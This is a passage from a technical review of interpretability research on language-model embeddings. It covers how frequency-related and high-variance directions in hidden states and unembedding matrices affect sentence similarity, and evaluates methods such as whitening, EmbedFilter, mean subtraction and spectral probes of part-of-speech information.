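The head start resembles what statisticians call a prior, a probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a word w in a given context satisfies

log P(w | context) = log P(w) + log P(context | w) − log P(context)

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels in the softmax. That leaves the log frequency of the word plus a term for how well the context fits it. If "the" makes up 5% of a text and "heron" one word in 100,000, frequency alone puts "the" ahead by the natural logarithm of 5,000, or about 8.5. The outlier coordinates supply part of such a lead, while most of the others carry the evidence from the context.

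The outliers are constant, so they carry no information about a particular text, and it is fair to call them non-semantic when comparing two texts. They do carry information about the language as a whole, and they can also reflect a subject area. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on machine-learning abstracts, the rank correlation between the fixed bonuses and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

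The outliers also vary somewhat between inputs. Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens from its outliers alone, whereas constant outliers would always produce the same one. In several models, the values of some outliers also correlate with how common the predicted token is. These coordinates therefore seem to carry a little information about what kind of word comes next, which has more to do with grammar than with topic. Two unrelated passages could look alike because both stop just before "the".

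Replacing the outliers with their mean values would show how much this variation matters, but Macocco and colleagues only set them to zero. If the replacement preserved accuracy, as it did for massive activations in LLaMA2, the outliers would be little more than a fixed prior.

A preference for common words is a problem for some uses of the vectors but not others. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) studied hubs, which are items that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. In next-token prediction, the hubs are frequent tokens that suit the context, and they don't need correcting. Comparing hidden states by cosine or Euclidean distance, however, can produce hubs that do cause problems. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) addresses this second use, starting from the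 finding that frequent tokens' logits are especially sensitive to directions whose singular values lie at the edge of the unembedding matrix's range.

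## Filtering dominant directions out of sentence vectors

A sentence vector represents a whole text and is usually the hidden state of the last token or the average of the hidden states of all tokens. Search and clustering tools compare these vectors by cosine similarity. If dominant directions mask meaning, readout removal should make the comparisons more accurate. It often does for general language models, but much less for models trained specifically to compare texts.

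### Whitening

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, equalized the variance along all directions at once. They computed the mean μ and covariance matrix C of a sample of sentence vectors, factorized the matrix as C = QΛQᵀ, and replaced each vector x with

x̃ = (x − μ) Q Λ^(−1/2)

The columns of Q are the principal components, and Λ contains their variances. Dividing each component by the square root of its variance gives it a variance of 1. Standardization also scales each coordinate to a variance of 1, but it does not remove the correlations between coordinates.

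Whitening, with the mean and covariance computed from a separate collection of sentences, raised BERT-base's average correlation with human similarity ratings over seven datasets from 63.7 to 67.6, where 100 is perfect agreement. On one dataset, SICK-R, the score fell from 63.8 to 63.6, and to 60.6 when the mean and covariance came from SICK-R's own sentences. Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT already trained to compare sentences, gained less on average, from 75.0 to 76.8.

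Whitening treats all high variance as a nuisance, whatever it encodes. EmbedFilter, a newer method, is based on the more specific claim that sentence vectors contain too much of the model's bias toward common words.

### How EmbedFilter finds the directions

Songhao Wu, Zhongxin Chen and colleagues introduced EmbedFilter in June 2026 in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*. They extracted sentence vectors from three models with two existing prompts. With PromptEOL, they asked the model to sum up the text in one word. With ECHO, they gave the model the text twice and took the vector from the second copy, whose tokens can attend to the whole text.

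The team first applied the logit lens, which multiplies a sentence vector by the unembedding matrix as if the model were about to predict a word. For a passage about the inner workings of GPT, Mistral-7B's top tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar list.

They then constructed an "average token", a hidden state whose logits follow general word frequency. If W is the unembedding matrix and h a hidden state, the logits are hWᵀ, and they equal the log probabilities plus a constant. The team estimated token frequencies p̂ from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, left out the constant, and solved for the hidden state:

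ĥ = log(p̂) W⁺

Here W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ, which gives the best approximate solution when no exact one exists.

To find out which directions carry the frequent words, the team used logit spectroscopy, a method from Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. It starts from the singular value decomposition

W = U S Vᵀ

Each column vᵢ of V is a direction in hidden-state space, and its singular value σᵢ, on the diagonal of S, is the factor by which the matrix amplifies it. The team projected one direction at a time out of the average token and measured how much the logits ℓⱼ of the 100 most frequent tokens changed (the tilde marks their values after the removal):

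Δᵢ = Σⱼ |ℓ̃ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ − ℓⱼ| / Σⱼ |ℓⱼ|

The change was largest for the directions that the matrix amplifies most and those it amplifies least. Rare and random tokens were much less sensitive to these directions.

A barely amplified direction can still score high because its singular value cancels out. Removing vᵢ changes token j's logit by (ĥ·vᵢ) σᵢ Uⱼᵢ in size, and the pseudo-inverse makes ĥ·vᵢ equal to (log p̂·uᵢ)/σᵢ, where uᵢ is the matching column of U. A high score therefore means that the direction's pattern of logits across the vocabulary resembles word frequency. Only tests on real sentence vectors can show whether they have large components along that direction.

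EmbedFilter removes both ends and keeps the middle. If V_mid contains the middle columns of V, a sentence vector e becomes

e′ = e V_mid V_midᵀ

The filter keeps d/τ directions, where τ is the filtering ratio. Storing e·V_mid instead of e′ shortens each vector to d/τ numbers without changing the distances between filtered vectors. With τ = 8, Llama's vectors shrink from 4,096 numbers to 512. The filter needs no training because V comes directly from the model's weights.

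### Results by task

The team tested the filter on 49 datasets from MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. The table shows scores before and after filtering with τ = 2.

| Task type (datasets) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, PromptEOL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, ECHO | Llama-3.1-8B, PromptEOL | Llama-3.1-8B, ECHO | Mistral-7B, PromptEOL | Mistral-7B, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (10) | 63.0 → 69.5 | 64.0 → 70.8 | 75.2 → 76.7 | 70.4 → 74.4 | 64.2 → 66.6 | 72.8 → 74.7 |
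| Classification (12) | 69.2 → 70.3 | 64.9 → 67.4 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 68.8 → 69.8 | 71.3 → 71.2 | 71.6 → 71.8 |
| Clustering (11) | 34.9 → 39.2 | 30.2 → 36.9 | 39.3 → 40.7 | 38.9 → 42.6 | 33.4 → 36.2 | 32.4 → 36.1 |
| Pair classification (3) | 55.2 → 64.7 | 55.5 → 66.4 | 64.2 → 66.6 | 67.0 → 74.0 | 58.5 → 62.1 | 71.5 → 75.0 |
| Reranking (4) | 49.3 → 51.3 | 42.8 → 46.6 | 53.7 → 54.7 | 49.3 → 53.2 | 48.1 → 49.6 | 47.6 → 51.7 |
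| Retrieval (8) | 27.3 → 34.7 | 18.2 → 29.7 | 25.5 → 29.7 | 30.1 → 39.2 | 20.9 → 24.6 | 28.4 → 35.0 |
| Summarization (1) | 27.3 → 27.1 | 22.8 → 29.7 | 25.5 → 27.4 | 25.4 → 28.5 | 24.7 → 24.3 | 31.5 → 31.2 |
| Average (49) | 50.1 → 54.6 | 46.0 → 52.6 | 55.1 → 56.8 | 53.5 → 57.7 | 49.5 → 51.5 | 53.2 → 56.1 |

Qwen with ECHO improved by 6.5 points, which is the headline relative gain of 14.1%. The smallest average gain was 1.7 points, for Llama with PromptEOL.

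The differences between task types support the view that dominant directions hide meaning. Filtering raised scores by 4 to 12 points on retrieval, which ranks documents by similarity. It changed scores by at most 2.5 points on classification, where the trained classifier can reweight the directions itself.

The filter also helps less when the vectors are better to begin with. GenEOL, a method that takes more compute, combines several vectors for each sentence. Adding the filter raised its average score on the similarity tasks only from 77.7 to 78.4.

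The best filtering ratio depends on the model. Between τ = 2 and τ = 8, Llama's average with PromptEOL hardly changed (56.8 and 56.5), and Mistral's rose from 51.5 to 52.4. Qwen's average fell from 54.6 to 51.4, still above the unfiltered 50.1, but its classification score dropped to 66.1, three points below the unfiltered score. Qwen's vectors have only 896 numbers, so τ = 8 leaves 112. For Mistral, the team also shifted the range of directions that the filter keeps, so that at τ = 2 it drops the 128 most amplified directions and the 1,920 least amplified.

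### Which end of the spectrum matters

To test the choice of directions, Wu and colleagues removed different halves of Qwen's PromptEOL vectors.

| What they removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.1 |
| Both ends of the spectrum (EmbedFilter) | 54.6 |
| Least amplified half | 53.2 |
| Most amplified half | 47.5 |
| Middle of the spectrum | 47.1 |
| Directions with the highest Δᵢ | 54.2 |
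| Random half of the coordinates | 49.3 |

Removing the least amplified half alone produced about 70% of EmbedFilter's gain, while removing the most amplified half did harm, so "largest" is the wrong word for the directions EmbedFilter removes. A singular value of the unembedding matrix measures how strongly a direction affects the logits, not how large hidden states are along it. For example, a component of 10 along a direction with singular value 0.1 adds a vector of length 1 to the logits, while a component of 1 along a direction with singular value 5 adds a vector of length 5. But the first component contributes 100 times as much as the second to the sentence vector's squared length. Cosine similarity can therefore depend heavily on a direction that hardly affects the logits. The entropy neurons of GPT-2 Small write into such directions.

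A few of the 448 directions in the most amplified half could still mask meaning, even though removing the whole half is harmful. In LLaMA2, for instance, one singular value is far larger than the rest, and Cancedda found that its direction closely tracks token frequency.

The control with random coordinates shows that shortening the vectors does not in itself improve them. EmbedFilter removes directions rather than coordinates, so a random subspace would be a closer control, but the paper does not report one. A random subspace would probably not reproduce the gain, because projecting onto 448 random directions typically changes a cosine similarity by only a few hundredths.

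The evidence that frequent words cause the problem is weaker. Removing the directions with the highest Δᵢ, which the paper describes as the method's theoretical upper bound, scored slightly lower than removing both ends. Δᵢ is therefore at best a rough guide to which directions do harm.

The least amplified directions also clearly show the difference between the two kinds of removal. In LLaMA2-13B, Cancedda found that the start marker's spike, which creates the attention sink, lies almost entirely in the least amplified 5% of directions. When Cancedda removed weakly amplified directions right after layer 3, which produces the spike, the model continued a sentence about bear watching with strings of stray letters. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 but keeping the least amplified 5% raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

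Cancedda also replaced the filtered components with those of another text at the same position. This left the start marker unchanged, because its hidden state is the same in every text, and the last 5% were no longer especially important. So the running model needs these directions mainly for the start marker, but removing them from a finished sentence vector can help.

### Sentences in five languages

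In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested for masking using 1,200 sentences written for the test. They cover 40 properties, such as being hot, from 10 domains. Each property has six sentences in each of English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. In a check with native speakers of the four languages other than English, 94.5% of 960 judgments agreed with the intended meanings.

Godoy Ortiz averaged the hidden states of each sentence and compared three groups of sentence pairs. Same-property pairs express the same property, as in "The object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature". Same-domain pairs share a domain but differ in property, as in "The object is hot" and "The object is cold". Different-domain pairs combine, for example, a sentence about temperature with one about a rough surface. Each group contains pairs within one language and pairs across languages. A layer passed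 only if every type of same-property pair had a higher average cosine than every type of same-domain pair, and every type of same-domain pair had a higher average than every type of different-domain pair. The table shows how many layers passed after the top k principal components were removed.

| Model | Layers | k = 0 | k = 1 to 3 | k = 4 | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
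| Pythia-2.8B | 33 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 29 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 17 |

Removing these directions also made the vectors more useful for search. The task was to match a sentence in one language to the right one among 40 candidates in another, where random guessing succeeds 2.5% of the time. In the middle layer, accuracy rose from 22.5% to 60.8% in Llama, from 34.6% to 72.6% in Qwen, from 17.5% to 40.1% in Pythia and from 22.0% to 33.0% in Gemma. Accuracy improved for all five languages.

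The removed directions mostly encode which language a sentence is in. Before removal, sentences cluster by language, so two unrelated English sentences can have more similar vectors than a sentence and its translation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) reports the same for summaries of Swiss court cases, where the first principal component separates German from French.

This may explain why the ordering first appears at k = 4 in all four models. After centering, the average vectors of five languages lie in a space of at most four dimensions, so removing four components can erase the differences between them. Subtracting each language's own average would test this directly, but Godoy Ortiz reports neither this control nor one that removes random directions. Language differences can also make the strict test fail even if the pairs within each language are already in the right order. The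 result is good evidence that dominant directions hide similarity of meaning across languages, but weaker evidence that they hide it within a single language.

A second dataset contains 3,840 sentences for comparing phrases that become more specific, such as "environmental audit report", with phrases that mostly add expected details, such as "written dated report". In a blind test, annotators agreed with the intended difference in specificity in 179 of 180 comparisons. The more specific phrases moved further from the starting word, and their different wordings clustered more tightly. The clustering was already visible in the raw vectors, so it is weak evidence about masking.

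### Would flattening any high-variance direction help as much?

Whitening doesn't use word frequency or the unembedding matrix, so if it worked as well as EmbedFilter, the explanation based on frequent words would be much weaker. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen with PromptEOL, using both to shorten the vectors to 448 numbers. Whitening raised the average score from 50.1 to 53.0, about two thirds of EmbedFilter's gain, and beat EmbedFilter on pair classification (67.7 against 64.7). Most of the improvement in this model therefore does not require the unembedding matrix. The comparison covers only one model and omits a simpler alternative, subtracting the average sentence vector.

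Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) did test that alternative in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, on five models trained to produce embeddings. They rescaled all vectors to length 1 after each edit. The models also output vectors of length 1, so the length of the average vector shows how strongly the vectors point the same way. The table gives the change in average benchmark score in percentage points.

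| Model | Length of average vector | Average subtracted | Average's direction projected out | Average subtracted, top component removed | Full whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
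| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening made every model worse, but removing one shared direction slightly helped the models with long average vectors. Ren and colleagues found it striking that projecting out the average's direction had nearly the same effect as removing the top component, although the two directions are far from parallel. But the method they used to remove the top component, all-but-the-top with one component, also subtracts the average first. Subtracting the average alone gives most of the same gain, except in Snowflake-m, so removing the top component usually adds little.

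Removing a random direction changed nothing, but this is a weak control because it removes so little. In e5-large-instruct, a random direction typically accounts for a fraction of a percent of the vectors' squared length, while the direction of the average vector accounts for at least 72% (0.85²).

In a larger test of 38 models, projecting out the direction of the average vector clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none, although the team had deliberately added models with long average vectors. If masking were the cause, classification should benefit least. Rescaling may explain the gains. When the team subtracted the average without rescaling, e5-large-instruct gained only 0.07 points instead of 0.59. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the difference must come from tasks where length matters, such as training a classifier. Subtracting the average leaves this model's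 vectors about half as long, and a classifier that penalizes large weights can fit them more easily once their length is restored. Part of the small gain in these models may therefore be unrelated to masking.

Godoy Ortiz's data suggest why full whitening can do harm. Besides cosine similarity, the study used Mahalanobis distance, which, like whitening, divides differences along each principal component by the standard deviation. Exact translations were still the closest pairs. But in at least 84% of each model's layers, differently worded sentences about the same property were further apart than sentences from different domains. The likely reason is that topics differ along high-variance directions and wordings along low-variance ones, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks differences in topic relative to differences in wording. Removing only a few top components removes information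 about the sentence's language and leaves most of the topic information at its original scale.

Flattening seems to help most when the raw vectors are very similar to one another. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system that matches audio clips with captions. Without the input format intended for the caption model, the caption vectors had an average cosine of 0.946, and standardizing each coordinate raised the share of correct matches among the top ten results from 47.5% to 59.0%. With the intended format, the average cosine was only 0.61 to 0.64, and standardization raised the share from 59.3% to 62.6%. Switching to the intended format therefore helped about as much as standardizing the original vectors.

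However, high similarity between vectors does not guarantee that whitening will help. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports that whitening improved BERT's and RoBERTa's agreement with human ratings of word similarity by 0.05 to 0.19, on a scale up to 1. On the sentence pairs of STS-B, it left RoBERTa's score unchanged and lowered BERT's by 0.055. Su and colleagues found that whitening raised BERT's score on the same benchmark from 0.59 to 0.68, so the effect probably depends on how one builds and whitens the sentence vectors.

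Training for text comparison may correct some of the dominant directions. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, compared eight embedding models with the language models they were built from. The main change was in the first principal component, and adjusting this component aligned text vectors with key words of the text. A filter would then have less to correct, which fits the small gains in Ren and colleagues' table.

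### Directions that predict brain activity

Researchers can use human brain recordings to test which directions are useful without relying on similarity scores. In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used hidden states to predict the brain activity of people listening to a podcast, watching a film or hearing stories. Two of the datasets came from electrodes inside the skull and one from fMRI scans. The models included GPT-2, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa-large.

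The researchers first fitted a linear map W from the hidden states X to the brain responses. They then found the main patterns V_k in the predicted responses XW and traced them back to k directions in hidden-state space:

A_k = W V_k

Finally, they kept only these directions, trained a new predictor, and tested it on held-out recordings. For comparison, they did the same with the top k principal components of the hidden states.

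The brain-based directions reached 99% of their best performance with 1% to 3% of the dimensions, an average of 20 directions for the podcast, while principal components generally needed hundreds. Tens of directions learned from other participants were also enough to predict a new person's responses, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of one brain.

The top principal components are therefore a poor summary of what predicts brain activity. But the comparison favours the brain-based directions, because Paris and Finn used brain data to choose them and not to find the principal components. A similar gap would probably appear for almost any property that does not dominate the variance. They also did not try removing the top components, so their results do not show whether these components interfere with prediction or just contribute little to it.

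The brain-based directions also carry information other than meaning. A word's position in its sentence and the model's uncertainty about the next word were easier to decode from a few of these directions than from the same number of principal components. The volume of the speech was also easier to decode, although the models saw only transcripts. Even a GPT-2 with random weights significantly predicted activity at up to 317,000 points in the fMRI scans, compared with up to 343,000 for the trained GPT-2. These counts suggest that fairly simple properties of the words account for part of the match between the models and brain activity, although they don't measure how accurate the predictions were.

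## Parts of speech in the high-variance directions

A dominant direction that hides meaning might encode grammar. If it encodes tense, for example, two past-tense sentences about unrelated subjects look alike, but the model needs the tense to predict the next verb. Researchers have looked for grammatical information both in the directions along which hidden states vary most and in the directions that most affect the logits. Both are called "high-variance", although they can be very different.

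### Tense and punctuation in BERT and GPT-2

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, studied the first kind in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They clustered the final hidden states, subtracted each cluster's average, and removed each cluster's top principal components.

A test of what these components encode used 200 groups of six sentences. The sentences in each group had the same structure but unrelated meanings. The hidden states of full stops, commas, "the" and "of" often had their nearest neighbours in the same group, but less often after the components were removed. The largest components of these tokens' vectors therefore partly reflected sentence structure.

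In BERT, two uses of the same verb were 14.24 apart on average when they had the same tense but different senses, and 14.87 apart when they had the same sense but different tenses, so tense affected the distance more than sense did. After the removal, the distances were 10.50 and 10.32, so sense had a slightly larger effect. The order also reversed in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but the differences were only a few percent in most cases.

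The removal greatly improved similarity scores. On STS-B, GPT-2's correlation with human ratings rose from 24.8 to 62.3, where 100 is perfect agreement. Removing grammatical information can't account for all of the gain, because the top components of these models also contain the outlier coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel found. Most of the gain didn't require clustering, since removing the top components of all vectors together raised the score to 55.7.

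### Variance in the vocabulary

A May 2026 study of 17 newer language models proposes more broadly that high-variance directions mainly carry syntax, while the meanings of words lie in low-variance directions. However, this refers to variance in the unembedding matrix, not in the hidden states.

If uₜ is the matrix's row for token t and N is the number of tokens, the study's yardstick is

M = (1/N) Σₜ uₜ uₜᵀ

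This is the second moment of the rows, which is like a covariance matrix except that nobody has subtracted the average first. Its eigenvectors are the same directions that EmbedFilter sorts, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values divided by N. For a direction v of length 1,

vᵀ M v = (1/N) Σₜ (uₜ·v)²

The right-hand side is the average squared change in the logits when the final hidden state moves one unit along v. A high-variance direction in this sense is one that the unembedding matrix amplifies strongly. The formula does not contain hidden states, so it does not measure whether they vary along v.

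The two kinds of variance can differ greatly. In LLaMA2-13B, Cancedda found that the start marker's spike lies almost entirely in the least amplified 5% of directions. From about layer 13, other tokens that receive attention from many later tokens also have an increasing proportion of their length in these directions. The 2026 study would count all of this as low variance. Its results can therefore show whether grammar and word meaning differ in how directly they affect the output, but not what the dominant directions of the hidden states encode. The study acknowledges that the covariance of hidden states might reveal additional structure.

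### A control with the wrong directions

The study began as a test of a method for carrying concepts from one language to another. In 2024, Kiho Park and colleagues had proposed comparing two directions a and b with a "causal inner product", which is essentially

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ M⁻¹ b

with M computed after subtracting the average row. The inverse gives less weight to strongly amplified directions and more to weakly amplified ones. The 2026 team rescaled the space in this way and then fitted a rotation from one language's vectors to another's, for four pairs of European languages.

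To check whether the directions mattered, the team kept the eigenvalues of M but assigned them to random directions. This left the rescaling just as uneven but no longer aligned with the model's vocabulary. They found no evidence that the real directions worked better than the random ones (p = 0.95). Any benefit from the rescaling therefore seems to come from the general effect of evening out a fit, not from the directions in the unembedding matrix. The same control would be a good test of EmbedFilter, which also relies on these directions.

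### Where word-level concepts lie

The team then asked where concepts lie in this spectrum. For each of 27 concepts, it took a list of word pairs and averaged the difference between the two words' hidden states to get the concept's direction.

The study scores a direction by going through the eigenvectors of M from the most to the least amplified and plotting the cumulative share of the direction's squared length against the cumulative share of the total variance. The score, called the Gini deviation, is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal. It is positive if the direction lies mostly along strongly amplified eigenvectors and approaches −0.5 if it lies entirely along the weakest ones.

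All 17 models had negative scores, which averaged −0.282 and ranged from −0.076 in OLMoE-1B-7B to −0.436 in SmolLM2-1.7B. Fifteen additional categories of meaning, such as animals and their sounds, averaged −0.278.

A random direction scores below zero, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. For example, in a space with four eigenvectors that hold 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the variance, a random direction has only about a quarter of its squared length along the first, so it scores −0.27. In the study's nine Qwen models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.21.

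Concept directions scored only 0.082 lower on average than random directions of the same length, and they were further into the weakly amplified end in 13 of the 17 models. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.2, Mistral and OLMoE. In Llama-3.2-3B, the centre of the spectrum was the same for concept directions as for random ones (0.771).

The team repeated the measurement with concept directions found in two other ways, by training a linear probe for each concept and by using a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each entry on the list is called a latent, and ideally it is active only when the text has a specific recognizable feature.

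Both methods gave negative scores, but these provide little evidence when compared with the scores of random directions. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185, random directions −0.175, and differences of means −0.272. Differences of means may have scored lower because they include everything that changes between two sets of hidden states. A weakly amplified direction with very large values could dominate such a difference, whereas a probe can ignore that direction if it does not help separate the words.

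The scores also cast doubt on the division between syntax and meaning. The team counts only 7 of the 27 concepts as semantic. The others are mostly differences of form, such as singular and plural or two forms of a verb. The seven semantic concepts averaged −0.278, so the other 20 must also have averaged about −0.28. If weakly amplified directions encoded only meaning, grammatical differences should have scored closer to zero.

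Concept directions built from rows of the unembedding matrix instead of hidden states showed the opposite pattern, with an average score of +0.090 over 11 models. Part of this contrast is built in, because M summarizes the same rows and differences between them naturally follow its variance. But in the four models with a random-pair control, differences between random pairs of tokens scored −0.07 to −0.12, while the concept pairs scored +0.05 to +0.10. The unembedding matrix therefore places these word contrasts in directions that change the logits strongly.

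Hidden states seem to move away from this arrangement early on. Concept directions averaged −0.009 at the embedding layer, −0.171 after the first layer, −0.295 halfway through the network and −0.277 at the end. Random directions score around −0.2 in many of these models, so concepts start in directions that affect the logits more than random ones do and end in directions that affect them somewhat less.

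The results seem to conflict with those of EmbedFilter. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, concept directions scored −0.356, far toward the weakly amplified end. Yet EmbedFilter improved comparisons of meaning by removing the least amplified half of the directions from the same model's sentence vectors. Both findings can be true if these directions contain some information about words along with larger components unrelated to a text's topic. Removing them would then lose some meaning but remove more interference. The EmbedFilter test also used whole texts, while the concepts concern single words.

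The team cites the success of whitening as support for its account, because whitening enlarges low-variance directions. But Su and colleagues whitened sentence vectors according to the variance of those vectors, so their result provides little evidence about directions with low variance in the vocabulary.

### Adding part of a concept to a running model

The team also tested whether strongly amplified directions matter more for fluent text. It took the parts of each concept direction that lie in the most and least amplified tenths of the eigenvectors. It then added one part or the other to the residual stream at four layers, 50% to 87% of the way through the network, and measured perplexity on ten Wikipedia passages.

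The team tried six strengths in each of five models. Strong interventions ruined the predictions, so the team considered only the 13 settings in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. The two parts differed significantly in seven of these settings, and the strongly amplified part did more harm in all seven. The table shows the setting with the clearest difference for each model.

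| Model | Strength | Perplexity increase: strongly amplified part | Perplexity increase: weakly amplified part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 383% | 223% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 5.6% | 5.1% |

The difference in Mistral-7B was not significant, which leaves four models out of five, and Qwen2.5-3B is a doubtful member of the four. At strength 20, the strongly amplified part raised its perplexity by 82% and the weakly amplified part by about 197,000%. The team excluded this setting because the second increase exceeded their 1,000% limit, which they used to rule out broken models, but such a large difference between the two parts is still informative. The rule also excluded a large difference in the opposite direction, in Gemma-2-2B at strength 100. The team chose the limit after seeing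 the results, so the count of four depends on a choice they could have made differently.

Even where the difference is clear, it may be unrelated to syntax. Strongly amplified directions are, by definition, those that change the logits most per unit of length, so anything added along them late in the network can pass almost directly to the output and disturb the predictions, whether or not the model uses those directions for grammar. Perplexity also doesn't distinguish grammatical errors from unlikely word choices, so a test of the claim about syntax would need to count grammatical errors separately.

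### How much a tenth of the directions reveals

The part-of-speech test, which used readout removal, addresses grammar more directly. The team ran 500 English sentences through eight models, kept only a tenth of the directions in each hidden state, and trained a classifier to assign each word to one of 13 classes, such as noun, verb or preposition.

| Model | Most amplified tenth | Least amplified tenth | Random tenth | All directions |
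|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | 60.2% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 85.9% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 57.5% | 81.3% |

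The most amplified tenth did better than the least amplified tenth in six of the eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and worse in the two Qwen2.5 models. The sign of each difference stayed the same when the team kept 5% or 20% of the directions, although some of the smaller differences were no longer significant.

These gaps are evidence of a slight bias at most. With 6,585 words in the test, a gap of 1.6 points amounts to about 105 words. Words from the same sentence are not independent, but the significance tests treated them as if they were, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. Part-of-speech information is evidently spread across the whole space. Using all directions instead of the most amplified tenth raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points, far more than switching from one end of the spectrum to the other, and a random tenth came within five points of the most amplified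 tenth in every model.

The bias also depends on the language. On 500 Chinese sentences, the least amplified tenth did better in both models tested, by 5.1 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 1.3 points in Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B had shown the expected pattern in English.

Word frequency could explain some of the English result. The most amplified direction in LLaMA2 tracks token frequency, and function words such as "the" and "of" are much more common than most nouns and verbs. A classifier given only a word's frequency could therefore predict its part of speech better than chance. When the team weighted the vocabulary by frequency to measure concept directions, the negative scores became stronger, but this does not rule out a frequency effect in the part-of-speech probes.

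### Word class and sentence structure

A word's part of speech doesn't determine its grammatical role, since the noun "walk" can be either the subject or the object of a sentence. Houghton and colleagues measured part of speech and grammatical role in six small models, using 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects.

At the deepest layer, the difference between nouns and verbs accounted for only 1.5% to 3.1% of the variation in the hidden states of the first group of words. The identity of the word accounted for 19% to 36%, and most of the rest depended on the context. The difference between subjects and objects accounted for only 1.1% to 2.6%.

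The unembedding matrix increased the share of structure due to word class in all six models. Excluding variation from context, word class made up 5% to 10% of the structure before the matrix and 12% to 15% after it. The share due to grammatical role changed much less in five of the models and fell from 7.8% to 2.6% in the smallest Pythia model. These results support a narrow version of the 2026 study's claim. The output stage amplifies the difference between nouns and verbs, probably because different kinds of words follow them, but the finding does not extend to grammatical role.

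Removing the shared direction for word class doesn't remove the word-class information either. Houghton and colleagues removed the average difference between nouns and verbs from every finished hidden state, then trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe was still right 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they did the same for subjects and objects, it was right 84% of the time. The difference between a word's two uses varies from word to word, so a single shared direction captures only part of it.

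Claims about sentence structure need separate evidence, such as the averages over sentences with the same syntax in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) or ablations of the neurons that grammar depends on.

### Directions that are active on many tokens

Sparse autoencoders provide further evidence of what a model represents most of the time. Most of their latents are active on few tokens, but some are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these dense latents were a by-product of training the autoencoder. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

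They took the hidden states of layer 25, removed all the directions along which the dense latents write, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. When they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents instead, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer did not eliminate dense latents either. The hidden states themselves must therefore contain directions that are in use on a large share of tokens. Because this was readout removal, the experiment does not show whether the model needs these directions.

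Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent movement both ways along one line. Sun and colleagues identified six types:

- *Position latents* follow the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. Those for sentences and paragraphs are mostly in the first ten layers.
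- *Context-binding latents*, in the middle layers, stand for different topics in different texts. In one text, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.
- *Nullspace latents* read from the ten directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. Some of them regulate the entropy of the predictions through the final normalization, like the entropy neurons of GPT-2.
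- *Alphabet latents* raise or lower the scores of tokens that start with a particular letter.
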